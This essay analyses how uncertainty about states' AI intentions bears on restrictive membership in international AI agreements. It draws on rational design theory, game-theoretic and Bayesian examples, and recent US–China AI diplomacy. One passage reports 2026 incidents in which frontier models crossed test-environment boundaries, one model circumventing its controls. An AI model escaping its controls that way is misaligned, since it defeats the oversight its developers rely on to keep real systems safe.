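# Restrictive membership under uncertainty about states' AI intentions

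## Membership as a design choice in agreements between states

States that set up an international arrangement have to decide who may join it and on what terms. They have done so for trade bodies, military alliances and arms control treaties, and now face the same decision for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, backed a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Some other proposals would admit any sovereign state, and some would admit only states that share certain values.

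One conjecture from the theory of international institutions is that states make membership more restrictive when they are unsure what their potential partners want. Restrictive membership here means entry rules that some interested states cannot or will not meet. But the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and each has serious doubts about what the other intends to do with them, so a strict entry test could leave out a state that the arrangement most needs to cover.

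### The rational design framework

The conjecture comes from *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001), the framework article for a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Koremenos and colleagues observe that institutions differ enormously, for example in whether they are open to nearly every state or only to a region, and in whether they give each state one vote or weight the votes. They argue that these differences are not random, because states build institutions to further their own goals and so pick features that fit the cooperation problem they face. They define an institution as any explicit, negotiated arrangement that requires, forbids or permits behaviour, which includes a bare bilateral treaty as well as the World Health Organization.

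This premise has critics on two sides. Realists think institutions do little more than reflect state power, while constructivists credit them with an independent role in spreading norms. Koremenos and colleagues answer the realists with the example of Japan and Germany, which were major powers by 2001 but still played modest roles in the United Nations because they had been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 to keep them off the Security Council. States fight over membership because founders' choices about who gets in can outlast the balance of power that produced them.

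The framework has five design features: membership, the scope of issues covered, the centralization of tasks, control over decisions (mostly voting rules) and flexibility when circumstances change. Membership covers who belongs, what a state must do to join, and whether there are different classes of member. The founders choose the membership, whereas the number of states with a stake in the issue depends on the problem itself. For example, sulphur from factories in the American Midwest falls as acid rain on two countries, while greenhouse gases from the same factories affect far more. Many states have a stake in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, but a particular agreement might include two states or nearly two hundred.

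Koremenos and colleagues illustrate the choice with an imaginary institution to govern trade in cloned human organs, an example that applies to AI with little change. The founders could admit only countries with advanced medical industries, since the rules would mainly govern those countries' conduct. But states left outside might evade or undermine the rules, which is a practical reason to admit more of them.

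### Enforcement, distribution and three kinds of uncertainty

In this framework, the membership rule that suits an issue depends on what makes cooperation hard. An *enforcement problem* is the strength of each party's incentive to cheat on an agreement that benefits all. For example, two governments might both be safer under a cap on the size of AI training runs, yet each could gain a lead by secretly exceeding it.

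Koremenos and colleagues propose to measure the problem by how much the parties must value the future for cooperation to hold. A textbook repeated game shows what that means. Suppose that a year of mutual compliance is worth R to each state, a year without any agreement is worth P, and a year of cheating on a compliant partner is worth T, with T > R > P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's. If one violation ends the agreement for good, a state does at least as well by complying when

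R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold is 0.5. If T increases to 9 because a secret training run now gives a much larger advantage, the threshold rises to 0.75. The threshold depends on the issue, not on how patient the states are, so two governments that could sustain the first deal may fail at the second even if neither has changed.

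A *distribution problem* arises when several agreements would leave everyone better off but the parties disagree about which to choose. For example, a ceiling on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, could freeze every state at its present level or allot each the same amount. States that are ahead would favour the freeze, and states that are behind would favour the equal allotment. The problem is worst when one side's gain is entirely the other's loss.

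Uncertainty comes in three kinds, which correspond to the choices, the consequences and the preferences in any strategic situation:

- *Uncertainty about behaviour* is being unable to see whether another state is doing what it promised. A foreign data centre may or may not be running a forbidden training run.
- *Uncertainty about the state of the world* is not knowing what consequences actions will have, such as how dangerous a model trained with ten times the compute would be.
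- *Uncertainty about preferences* is not knowing what another state wants, for example whether it is building frontier AI for its own security or to dominate others.

Asking a government what it wants reveals little about its preferences, because it may have reason to misrepresent them in both words and actions. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of India's nuclear tests, which a neighbour could interpret as an attempt to gain at Pakistan's expense or as a defence against China.

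The three kinds of uncertainty often occur together. When European governments restricted imports of American beef produced with hormones, outsiders could not tell whether they were protecting consumers' health or farmers' profits. There was also scientific doubt about the hormones until a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that they posed no health threat. Labelling the beef would have let shoppers decide for themselves, but nobody was confident that they could monitor the labels.

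Distinguishing the three is still useful because resolving one can leave another unresolved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of possible treaty terms, assumes that signatories hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted AI development, but two governments could share those beliefs and still want opposite things from the technology.

### The three membership conjectures

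The framework yields sixteen conjectures, three of them about membership. M1 reads: "Restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem." Its reasoning goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that collective action becomes harder as a group grows. A club good, which is a benefit that members can withhold from everyone else, also makes cooperation easier because it gives states a reason to accept the conditions of joining. Where hardly any state gains by cheating, as with technical standards, Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to be inclusive.

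M2, "Restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences," concerns states' motives. An applicant may be a cooperator, which would keep an agreement if others did, or an exploiter, which would break it even then. If the founders set an entry condition burdensome enough to deter exploiters but not cooperators, the two types act differently (theorists call this separating), and membership becomes a costly signal of what a state wants. The WTO, for instance, requires applicants to bring key domestic economic rules into line with its own. If joining requires almost nothing, both types join, and the members can't learn from this which type an applicant is.

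M3, by contrast, reads: "Inclusive membership increases with the severity of the distribution problem." When two states each care about doing better than the other, that concern can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Adding states weakens this effect because each rival's relative gain matters less. It also allows trade-offs, since a state that loses ground to one partner may gain on another.

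"The Rational Design of International Institutions" deliberately calls its claims conjectures, because it sketches their logic and points to close variants that other scholars have derived formally, but does not derive them itself. Later tests have had mixed results. Each conjecture also describes what happens when one factor changes and the others stay constant, which rarely happens outside a model. The paper holds that its framework can support policy advice, but the framework's main purpose is to explain what states do. Even a well-confirmed M2 would not show that a strict entry test is wise in any given case.

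The conjectures can also conflict. On any issue where cheating is tempting and the parties disagree over shares, M1 implies narrower membership and M3 implies wider membership. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a different design feature to address one of the problems. For example, an agreement could restrict membership to limit cheating and widen its scope so that a state that loses on one issue can win on another.

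M1 and M2 point in the same direction but rest on different assumptions about states' goals. The public-goods reasoning behind M1 assumes that all the states share a goal but are tempted to let others carry the burden. M2 is about screening, which means setting entry conditions so that applicants sort themselves by type, and screening only makes sense if some applicants do not share the goal. If every government wants safe AI but is tempted to cut corners, an entry test for good intentions would reveal very little because everyone would pass it, and inspection after entry would be more useful.

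A cap on frontier training would probably involve all of these pressures: a large reward for cheating, doubt about rivals' motives, and disagreement over who gives up most. The framework does not rank them. The same argument over how broad membership should be already appears in the literature on AI bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals, reports the worry that very broad forums move slowly and settle for the lowest common denominator, and the reply that a forum without China risks producing a fractured and ineffective regime.

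### Three meanings of "restrictive"

People call a group restrictive for at least three reasons, and M2 is about only one of them.

A group may be small without being selective. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November the plans for the dialogue included sharing testing methods, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military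 AI*). Neither country had to pass an entry test to join this two-member arrangement, so its small size is no evidence of what either one wants.

An agreement can instead set demanding conditions and admit any state willing to meet them, and the resulting group can be very large. Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which asks most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons. Koremenos and colleagues argue that the few states that stay out send a strong and clear signal, because they generally refuse to sign when they could have signed and disobeyed. M2 needs this kind of restriction, in which applicants reveal their intentions by what they are willing to give up.

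Members can also exclude a state because of what it is, regardless of what it offers to do. In *Discriminatory Clubs*, the political scientist Christina Davis argues that the core members of international organizations use membership to favour allies and keep out rivals. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* (Carnegie 2024) reviews the evidence and sets out the motives. One is a fear that rivals will cheat, which is close to the worry behind M2. Another is wanting to deny a rival economic gains that would make it stronger, which members might want even if they knew exactly what the rival intended. A state excluded on such grounds has no way to prove itself, because the members offer it no terms to accept.

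In practice, organizations do not clearly separate conditions from identity. Davis found that WTO members let rivals in later and set them harder requirements, and many organizations keep their entry criteria vague, which leaves members free to do this. AI bodies also mix the two. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by their criteria for entry. Four are open to all states, including WAICO itself, a Chinese-led organization that is still a proposal. Four require shared values, three are regional, and one, the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, requires capability. The remaining three, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain, are labelled only "club". A regional criterion excludes by identity, because a state cannot change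 its location. A values criterion could be a condition, if a state can satisfy it by changing its conduct, or a matter of identity, if the members have decided beforehand who counts as like-minded.

### What AI arrangements might do, and for whom

How much a strict entry rule weakens an arrangement depends on what the arrangement is for. Sharing safety research is a relatively modest aim, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for states to pool money and talent in a joint laboratory. States might also control the supply of specialised AI chips, or limit training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit training. Its executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and each could veto proactive decisions, which require consensus.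 Their lead over other states justifies their place on the council. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from third-placed South Korea. China's models are close behind American ones despite its small share of compute. As of March 2026, the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). A research-sharing group could do useful work without one of these two states, but a limit on training could not do much unless both joined. The state outside would be free to build what the members had given up, and the members would then have less reason to keep their promise.

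## Doubt about what states want and doubt about what AI will do

A state that stays outside a limit on AI training may want to dominate the others, or it may simply doubt that the limit is needed. An entry test is meant to deal with the first possibility, but it can't show how dangerous the next generation of AI systems will be. Koremenos and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect membership rules to reduce uncertainty about preferences but not about the state of the world. Founders who confuse the two may shut out a government that shares their goals but has interpreted the technical evidence differently.

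### A remedy for each kind of uncertainty

When states don't know what their actions will lead to, Koremenos and colleagues expect them to pool research, as they do in Antarctica, and to write terms they can change later. Flexible terms help because cautious states hesitate to commit to a bargain that could turn out badly for them. The Antarctic Treaty began with a thirty-year learning phase in which the parties met regularly and could amend it only by unanimous consent. After that, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule, and by then they all knew much more about how the treaty worked. States may also insist on a veto to protect themselves if the facts turn out to be unfavorable.

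*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* applies the same idea to a cap on training compute, which members would raise in steps as they met agreed conditions. The paper recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions. It also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre facility so far, which took about four months, so members would have some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

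Flexible terms do not help states observe each other's behaviour, so monitoring is also needed. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to assign monitoring to a central body, which can record who has kept their promises and help other states distinguish deliberate cheating from an excusable lapse.

| What states are unsure about | Main remedy | What the remedy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences (what another state wants) | Entry conditions that only a cooperator would accept | How dangerous more capable AI would be |
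| State of the world (what actions will lead to) | Pooled research, revisable terms, vetoes | What each member wants to do with the findings |
| Behaviour (whether another state keeps its promise) | Monitoring by a shared body | Whether a compliant state would still comply if nobody were watching |

The remedies overlap a little. A state that agrees to inspection, for example, reveals something about its goals before the inspectors have found anything.

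### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a group of states proposes a cap on training compute and a state with a large AI industry refuses to join. It may be seeking dominance. It may think the danger is small and the cap would slow its economic growth for no good reason. Or it may agree about the danger and want the cap to work, but fear that others will cheat in secret and leave it behind.

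The founders should respond differently in each case. They have good reason to guard against a state that seeks dominance. A state that thinks the danger is small might change its mind if it saw better evidence, or might accept a cap that lapses if the danger doesn't appear. A state that fears cheating needs assurance that someone will check for it. If the founders exclude all three, they lose two they could have won over.

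Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a refusal should tell the founders. The numbers here are invented. The founders start with a 50% probability that the state is an exploiter. Exploiters refuse 90% of the time. Cooperators refuse 10% of the time if they think AI dangerous and 70% of the time if they don't. Writing r for the overall share of cooperators that refuse,

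P(exploiter | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × r).

If 90% of cooperators think AI dangerous, r is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16, and the refusal raises the probability that the state is an exploiter from 50% to about 85%. If only 30% of them think so, r is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52, and the probability rises to only about 63%. The difference comes entirely from the cooperators' beliefs about AI, since exploiters behave the same way in both cases. If the founders excluded every state that refused, they would lose 16% of the cooperators in the first case and 52% in the second.

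Fear of cheating can make a refusal as hard to interpret as disagreement about the danger does. In the earlier case where 90% of cooperators think AI dangerous, a tenth of these worried cooperators refuse. If nobody could inspect data centres, and half of the worried cooperators refused as a result, r would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7, which is 0.52 again, and the founders' estimate would return to 63%.

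The example probably makes the test look more informative than it is, because it assumes that exploiters nearly always refuse. If nobody can check on them, many exploiters would do better to sign and cheat. If they refuse only half the time, a refusal raises the probability that a state is an exploiter to about 76% when most cooperators think AI dangerous. When most do not, a refusal lowers that probability slightly, to 49%, because cooperators are then more likely than exploiters to refuse.

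### How far governments disagree about the danger

No real figures exist to replace the invented 90% and 30%, so the evidence on governments' beliefs is indirect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts think loss of control is implausible, while others think human extinction is a plausible result. The report attributes this disagreement to differing views on whether AI systems will become capable of escaping human control, whether they will tend to use that ability, and whether people will deploy them where they could do great harm.

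Their evidence ends before December 2025, when they judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. Worrying incidents have occurred since then. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites cases from the summer of 2026 in which frontier models crossed the intended boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. In an incident at OpenAI, a model circumvented its controls, while in others at Anthropic, researchers had misconfigured the test environment.

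Two governments could also agree on all of this and still disagree about when to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A state that takes the danger seriously might therefore still refuse a cap this year because it wants another year of evidence.

Participation in the safety report is weak evidence of what any government believes. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it, including China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but declined to back this one. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report does not claim to represent the governments' views. A government can nominate an adviser without being worried about AI, or stay away for reasons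 unrelated to risk.

On the Chinese side, the World Internet Conference's study has mostly Chinese contributors and states that it represents no country's position. It ranks misuse and crime, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks, and calls the likelihood of catastrophe uncertain. But it also warns that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable, and urges caution in developing it until its safety is adequately assured. The study does not cover military AI, where the two governments have most reason to distrust each other.

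The official statements are vaguer. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in September 2026, the White House and China's State Council published almost the same sentence about a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and neither specifies which risks or how large they are. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The World Internet Conference reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed the best human performance across important domains. A joint sentence about the risks of superintelligence could therefore refer to today's chatbots or to a system that nobody has built.

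The two leaders differed more openly on what to do about AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Trump's stated reason for avoiding new guardrails was to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026).

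An official in Beijing trying to interpret that remark would face the problem from the worked example. A wish to preserve leadership could reflect a drive for dominance, a low estimate of the danger, or a fear that China would race ahead while America held back. Xi's remark is no easier to interpret in Washington, since a government can call for human control without giving anything up. By November the American position sounded somewhat different. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

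Both governments now publicly acknowledge that AI carries risks worth discussing with a rival. Their statements don't show how much either would give up to reduce those risks, which a founder of a compute cap would need to know.

### Whether to assess the danger before screening states

The worked example gives a reason to do the science first. If a shared assessment raised the proportion of cooperators who think AI dangerous from 30% to 90%, far fewer of them would refuse the cap, and the founders could draw a firmer conclusion about any state that still refused. Agreement about the danger may also make states more willing to accept monitoring. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that states let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war, and that they might otherwise have considered the inspections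 too costly or intrusive. The nuclear example is consistent with this, but it is only one case, and great-power pressure presumably mattered too.

Some pooled work already exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities. According to the World Internet Conference, a scientific panel at the United Nations released a preliminary report in July 2026, and government institutes from several countries have jointly tested AI systems. The conference's own assessment of 24 countries found particularly clear gaps in reporting incidents and in exchanging risk information across borders, so the capacity for a shared assessment is still limited.

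But there are good reasons not to make everything wait for it. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a committee could easily take longer than that to agree on a text. Companies also hold much of the evidence. They keep systems in-house that are more capable than the ones they release, and they disclose little about how they trained their systems.

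Exploiters could also try to obstruct a shared assessment. A state that wants dominance can plausibly refuse a cap by saying it thinks the danger is small, but only while the question remains open, so it has a motive to keep it open. Koremenos and colleagues recognise the general problem that states may all gain from sharing information and still have individual reasons to share it selectively or dishonestly. Even an honest panel may not settle the matter. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that governments might reject an expert council's verdict because they weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts.

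The assessment could also show that the danger is smaller than the founders feared. More cooperators would then refuse the cap, but the cap would also be less needed.

On balance, shared assessment should start before screening and should include states that the founders suspect, because the founders need to know what those states believe. Screening can begin before the assessment reaches consensus. If a government has tested the same models as everyone else, accepted the results and still refuses the cap, the founders can infer much more about its aims than they could from a refusal made before anyone had compared evidence. Before that comparison, founders who treat a refusal as proof of bad intent will often be wrong.

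### Whether the two doubts can be separated

All of this assumes that what a state wants is separate from what it believes about AI. A critic could object that intentions depend on beliefs about what the technology can do. A government may try to gain decisive military superiority through AI if it expects the technology to provide it, but would hardly try if it expected only better office software.

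We can test this with the repeated game from the previous section, which uses invented payoffs. In that game, a secret training run was worth 9 to the cheater, so cooperation would hold only if a state gave next year's benefits a weight of at least 0.75. A state whose weight is 0.6 would therefore cheat. If that state comes to believe that a secret run has a one-in-five chance of ending in a disaster worth −11 to it, the run's expected value falls to 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the state complies. The new belief turns the state from an exploiter into a cooperator, even though what it wants has not changed.

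The objection is right about the labels "exploiter" and "cooperator". They describe what a state would do under an agreement, which depends on its beliefs about AI as well as its goals. An entry test that sorts states by type therefore partly sorts them by those beliefs, and a state can pass one year and fail the next because a new study has made it less worried about AI.

But states' goals still matter. Suppose a second state has the same weight of 0.6 but cares much more about dominance, and values a successful secret run at 14. With the same evidence of a one-in-five chance of disaster, the run is worth 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 11 = 9 to this state. The threshold is then 0.75, so it still cheats. Both states would have cheated without the evidence, which deters only the first.

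States have also faced one of these doubts without much of the other. Koremenos and colleagues observe that environmental negotiators face enormous scientific uncertainty but have a fairly good idea of what other states want. Late in the Cold War, each superpower knew roughly what forces the other had but was unsure what it meant to do with them. With AI, governments face a lot of both kinds of doubt at once.

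The distinction between these two kinds of doubt is least reliable when a government's goals shape its beliefs. Leaders who want to win a race have a reason to persuade themselves that it is safe, and new evidence might not change their minds. Outsiders would be unable to tell them from leaders who understood the danger and accepted it. Evidence may also come too late to distinguish the two groups if the only convincing proof that a system is dangerous comes from building it.

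## Enforcement: when a smaller group helps and when it leaves out the problem

Governments that agree about the danger of AI may still break an agreement to limit it, because each would gain by cheating while the others complied. M1 is the conjecture that membership becomes more restrictive as this enforcement problem gets worse. The argument for it is reasonable, but M1 failed all of its first tests. One reason, which also applies to AI, is that a group that keeps out an unreliable state may be keeping out the source of the danger.

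### Why fewer members might mean less cheating

Olson's point about group size is that when a group shares a benefit, each member receives only a fraction of the good its own effort does, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a safety measure costs a state 3 and prevents damage worth 12. (All the payoffs, compliance rates and risks in this section's examples are invented.) If three states share the benefit equally, each gains 4, so any of them would pay for the measure even if the others did nothing. If six states share it equally, each gains only 2, so none would pay.

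The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued that states would cooperate more often if they replaced large negotiations with two-party deals. But Koremenos and colleagues point out that states can't divide up some problems this way for technical reasons, and shouldn't divide up others because success depends on everyone acting together.

George Downs and David Rocke, who used game theory to study the limits of cooperation, found a further drawback of size. If members can punish a violator only by suspending their own compliance, the punishment also hurts members that did nothing wrong. In a treaty among three states, two have to stop cooperating whenever the third violates it. The third state need not be dishonest, because the argument is about states that may lack the capacity to comply. A government that sincerely supported a cap on AI training but couldn't control its companies would cause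 the same problem.

The repeated game described earlier shows how this limits a group's size. There, with R = 3 and P = 1, the weight δ that a state gave to next year's benefits had to reach 0.5 when cheating paid 5, and 0.75 when it paid 9. Now suppose that the state has k partners, and that each of them has a 5% chance every year of committing a violation, deliberate or not, that ends the agreement for everyone. The agreement survives the year with probability 0.95 to the power k, and the condition for complying becomes

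δ × 0.95^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Future benefits now count for less because they may never arrive. When the payoff from cheating is 5, a state with one partner needs a δ of about 0.53 to comply, and a state with nine partners needs about 0.79. The group can't exceed fourteen members, because with a fifteenth the required δ would be above 1 and no state would comply, however much it valued the future. When the payoff from cheating is 9, the limit falls to six members. This is a simple form of M1's prediction that a greater temptation to cheat means a smaller group.

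A very small group can still fail. If a secret training run could give a state lasting military superiority, worth 41 in this game, the threshold would be 38/40, or 0.95. A single partner with a 5% chance of a violation would then push the required δ to 1, so even two states could not keep the agreement. Koremenos and colleagues similarly argue that if a first strike can paralyse an opponent, the difficulty of enforcing an arms control agreement matters far more than the levels of arms it allows.

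The limits of fourteen and six also depend on how the members punish a violation. If they could cut off the violator and keep cooperating with each other, a fifteenth member would do much less harm. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. If members could withhold the keys from a single violator, they could punish it without giving up the agreement. The paper assumes that no such system will exist and that states will comply mainly to protect their reputations.

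### Benefits that members can keep for themselves

Olson's argument needs a further step to reach M1, because it concerns how many states share a benefit, and founders can't change that number by leaving a state off the membership list. In the safety measure example, a treaty among three of the six states would still give half the benefit to the three outside. The political scientist Robert Pahre showed that restricting membership is a mistake when nobody can be excluded from the benefit, and that large groups can cooperate under certain conditions. Koremenos and colleagues reply that his result is vulnerable to bad information.

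The economist James Buchanan studied club goods, which members can keep from outsiders. A member that cheats can therefore lose access to them. Whether a group can withhold a benefit depends on the issue. Koremenos and colleagues contrast military alliances with cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. An alliance can refuse to defend a non-member, but states that cut their CFC emissions protect the ozone layer for everyone, including states that keep emitting.

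Members can withhold some of AI's benefits from outsiders, but not all of them. States can refuse to sell outsiders advanced chips, developers can deny them access to a model, and a joint laboratory can share its findings only with members. But an accident or misuse outside the group could still harm every member, for example if a developer in a non-member state lost control of a powerful system or someone there used AI to make a dangerous pathogen. Outsiders also benefit from the members' caution, even if they take no precautions themselves.

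Chips can lose their value as an inducement over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a state with a twenty-seventh of the compute used to train today's best model could train an equally capable one three years from now, if it learned of the improved methods. An export ban therefore delays other states, and the length of the delay depends on whether the members can also keep research from spreading. This is one reason the draft agreement restricts some AI research as well as training.

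Safety research is a special case because members could keep it secret but would often be foolish to do so. When an outsider uses a method that prevents a model from escaping its developer's control, everyone is safer. Members would have a reason to withhold the research only if it also helped the outsider build stronger systems, or if the threat of withholding it was likely to bring the outsider into the group. M1's reasoning is stronger for research that advances capabilities, since an unreliable member could take the results and give nothing back.

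### Why M1 failed its first tests

Eight case studies appeared in the same 2001 issue as the framework article, each evaluating the conjectures relevant to its material. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) added up the results in the issue's concluding article, *Rational Design*. Nearly 70% of the findings strongly supported the conjectures, and about 11% were strongly negative. The big surprise was M1, which was contradicted by all three studies that addressed it, two of them with qualifications. M2 and M3 each had strong support from two studies, and no study found significant evidence against either.

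The failure matters because Koremenos and colleagues wrote the conjectures before the case studies began and expected states to use membership to exclude those that would not cooperate. They later observed that institutions rarely expel a state. Formal models had suggested that expulsion could be useful. In work by Edward Schwartz and Michael Tomz, a central authority that can detect and expel shirkers makes continued membership more valuable to everyone else. But the threat of expulsion won't deter many states if they rarely carry it out.

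Expelling a state from an agreement that caps AI training might reward it for cheating, because a state that had trained a forbidden model in secret could then train the next one openly. Expulsion would hurt the state only if it also lost something it valued, such as a supply of chips, but the other members could take that away without expelling it.

Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, gave a more basic explanation by comparing problems in which all the states harm one another with problems in which the harm flows one way. When the harm is mutual, states tend to write narrow agreements and enforce them by reciprocity, so that each state's restraint depends on the others'. A country downstream on a polluted river can't use reciprocity, because it has no pollution to send back. It has to link the river to some other issue. Mitchell and Keilbach found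 that victims stronger than the polluter are likely to use sanctions, while weaker victims are more likely to offer rewards.

In either case the polluter has to be part of the arrangement. Koremenos and colleagues use the example of German factories that dump chemicals into a river and harm the Dutch downstream. An agreement that excluded Germany would do nothing about the dumping. The polluter also has little reason to join an agreement that relies on sanctions, since it can see that it would be the one punished. Downstream states may therefore have to pay it to stop, which leads to arguments over who should pay and may attract states that want the money more than they want to reduce pollution.

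In the cases that Mitchell and Keilbach studied, much depended on the states causing the harm. In 1959 Norway and the Netherlands left the international whaling agreement because they thought its quotas too strict. Later, other states used their right to opt out of particular quotas, and some of those quotas then bound only countries that did not hunt the species concerned. During the negotiations over the ozone layer, trade restrictions were unlikely to deter China and India, which had huge potential markets at home, so richer states turned to funding. Donors could then also threaten to stop the funding. But rewards can also have little effect. A detailed study cited by Mitchell and Keilbach concluded that the Rhine agreement changed France's behaviour only slightly.

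AI fits both patterns. The United States and China can each endanger the other, so each could make its own restraint conditional on the other's. Most other countries are in the position of the Dutch. They have no frontier developers to restrain, but they would still suffer from a disaster that began in a country that has them. If they formed a group that excluded the leading developers because those developers might cheat, the group's members could comply perfectly and still be in almost as much danger as before.

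### How much weight the scorecard can bear

Three studies are a small basis for rejecting M1, as are two supporting studies for accepting M2 or M3. Koremenos and colleagues warn against reading too much into cases where a problem and the predicted design feature occur together, because the same problem may exist elsewhere without leading to that feature. The support for M3 also relies on different reasoning from the original, which was that wide membership would help by creating more opportunities for trade-offs. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war found instead that it helped by signalling which states accepted a common set of rules. The support for M2 is closer to the original idea, and the main example is Andrew Kydd's study of how membership criteria help allies choose partners.

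John Duffield's "The Limits of 'Rational Design'" (2003) questioned the reach of the rational design project. The obvious way to test the membership conjectures more widely would be to use a large random sample of agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, built such a sample from treaties registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, but the book's conjectures concern centralization, scope, control and flexibility, not membership. Its opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, treats the number of states, and the differences among them, as conditions that help to explain the rest of a treaty's design. A treaty register would also be an awkward source for testing M1, because it records the states that joined but not those that wanted to join and were refused.

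The sample does show what states do about cheating other than exclude one another. Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring. Disarmament agreements, probably the closest comparison to a cap on AI training, rely heavily on it. Of these, 63% formally involve an intergovernmental organization in the monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. This is consistent with the 2001 result, though it doesn't prove that monitoring works better than exclusion. States that fear cheating over weapons often inspect one another, which requires them all to be in the agreement.

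Christina Davis's research examines who gets in and how members use entry rules against rivals. If those rivals are also the states most likely to cheat, their exclusion may seem to support M1 even though members are keeping them out because of rivalry. M1 is plausible, but it has done poorly in the very few tests so far.

### When coverage matters more than compliance

Founders who can't get both wide membership and reliable compliance need a way to weigh one against the other. One measure is the share of the world's AI development that follows the rules, which is the share the agreement covers multiplied by the rate of compliance.

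Suppose a selective club covers 75% of development and its members comply 90% of the time. The club then controls 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, of all development. A universal pact covers all development, but it includes less reliable states, so its compliance rate is only 65% and it controls 65%. The club controls slightly more, as M1 predicts.

The strict club can easily lose its lead. Companies may move their work to countries outside the club to escape its rules, or outsiders may expand because the members have slowed down. The club loses its lead if even 3 percentage points of development move outside. If 10 points move, it covers 65% of development and controls only 58.5%. A strict club therefore needs both members that follow its rules and a way to stop development from leaving, such as control over the chip supply.

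The same measure can help members decide whether to admit a particular state. Suppose a state with 15% of the world's development applies to join the club, and the members expect it to comply half the time. Admitting it would add 7.5 points to the share under control. But its violations might lead existing members to comply less, and if their compliance fell from 90% to 80%, the club would also lose 7.5 points. The members should therefore admit the state unless they expect this to reduce their own compliance by more than ten points. Downs and Rocke's argument about punishment is relevant here because a club that suspended its rules after every violation could easily lose more than that.

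Adding up shares makes sense for harms that accumulate, such as fraud carried out with AI, where controlling two thirds of the activity prevents roughly two thirds of the damage. It makes much less sense if one developer could cause a disaster for everyone, because the relevant measure is then the probability that no developer does.

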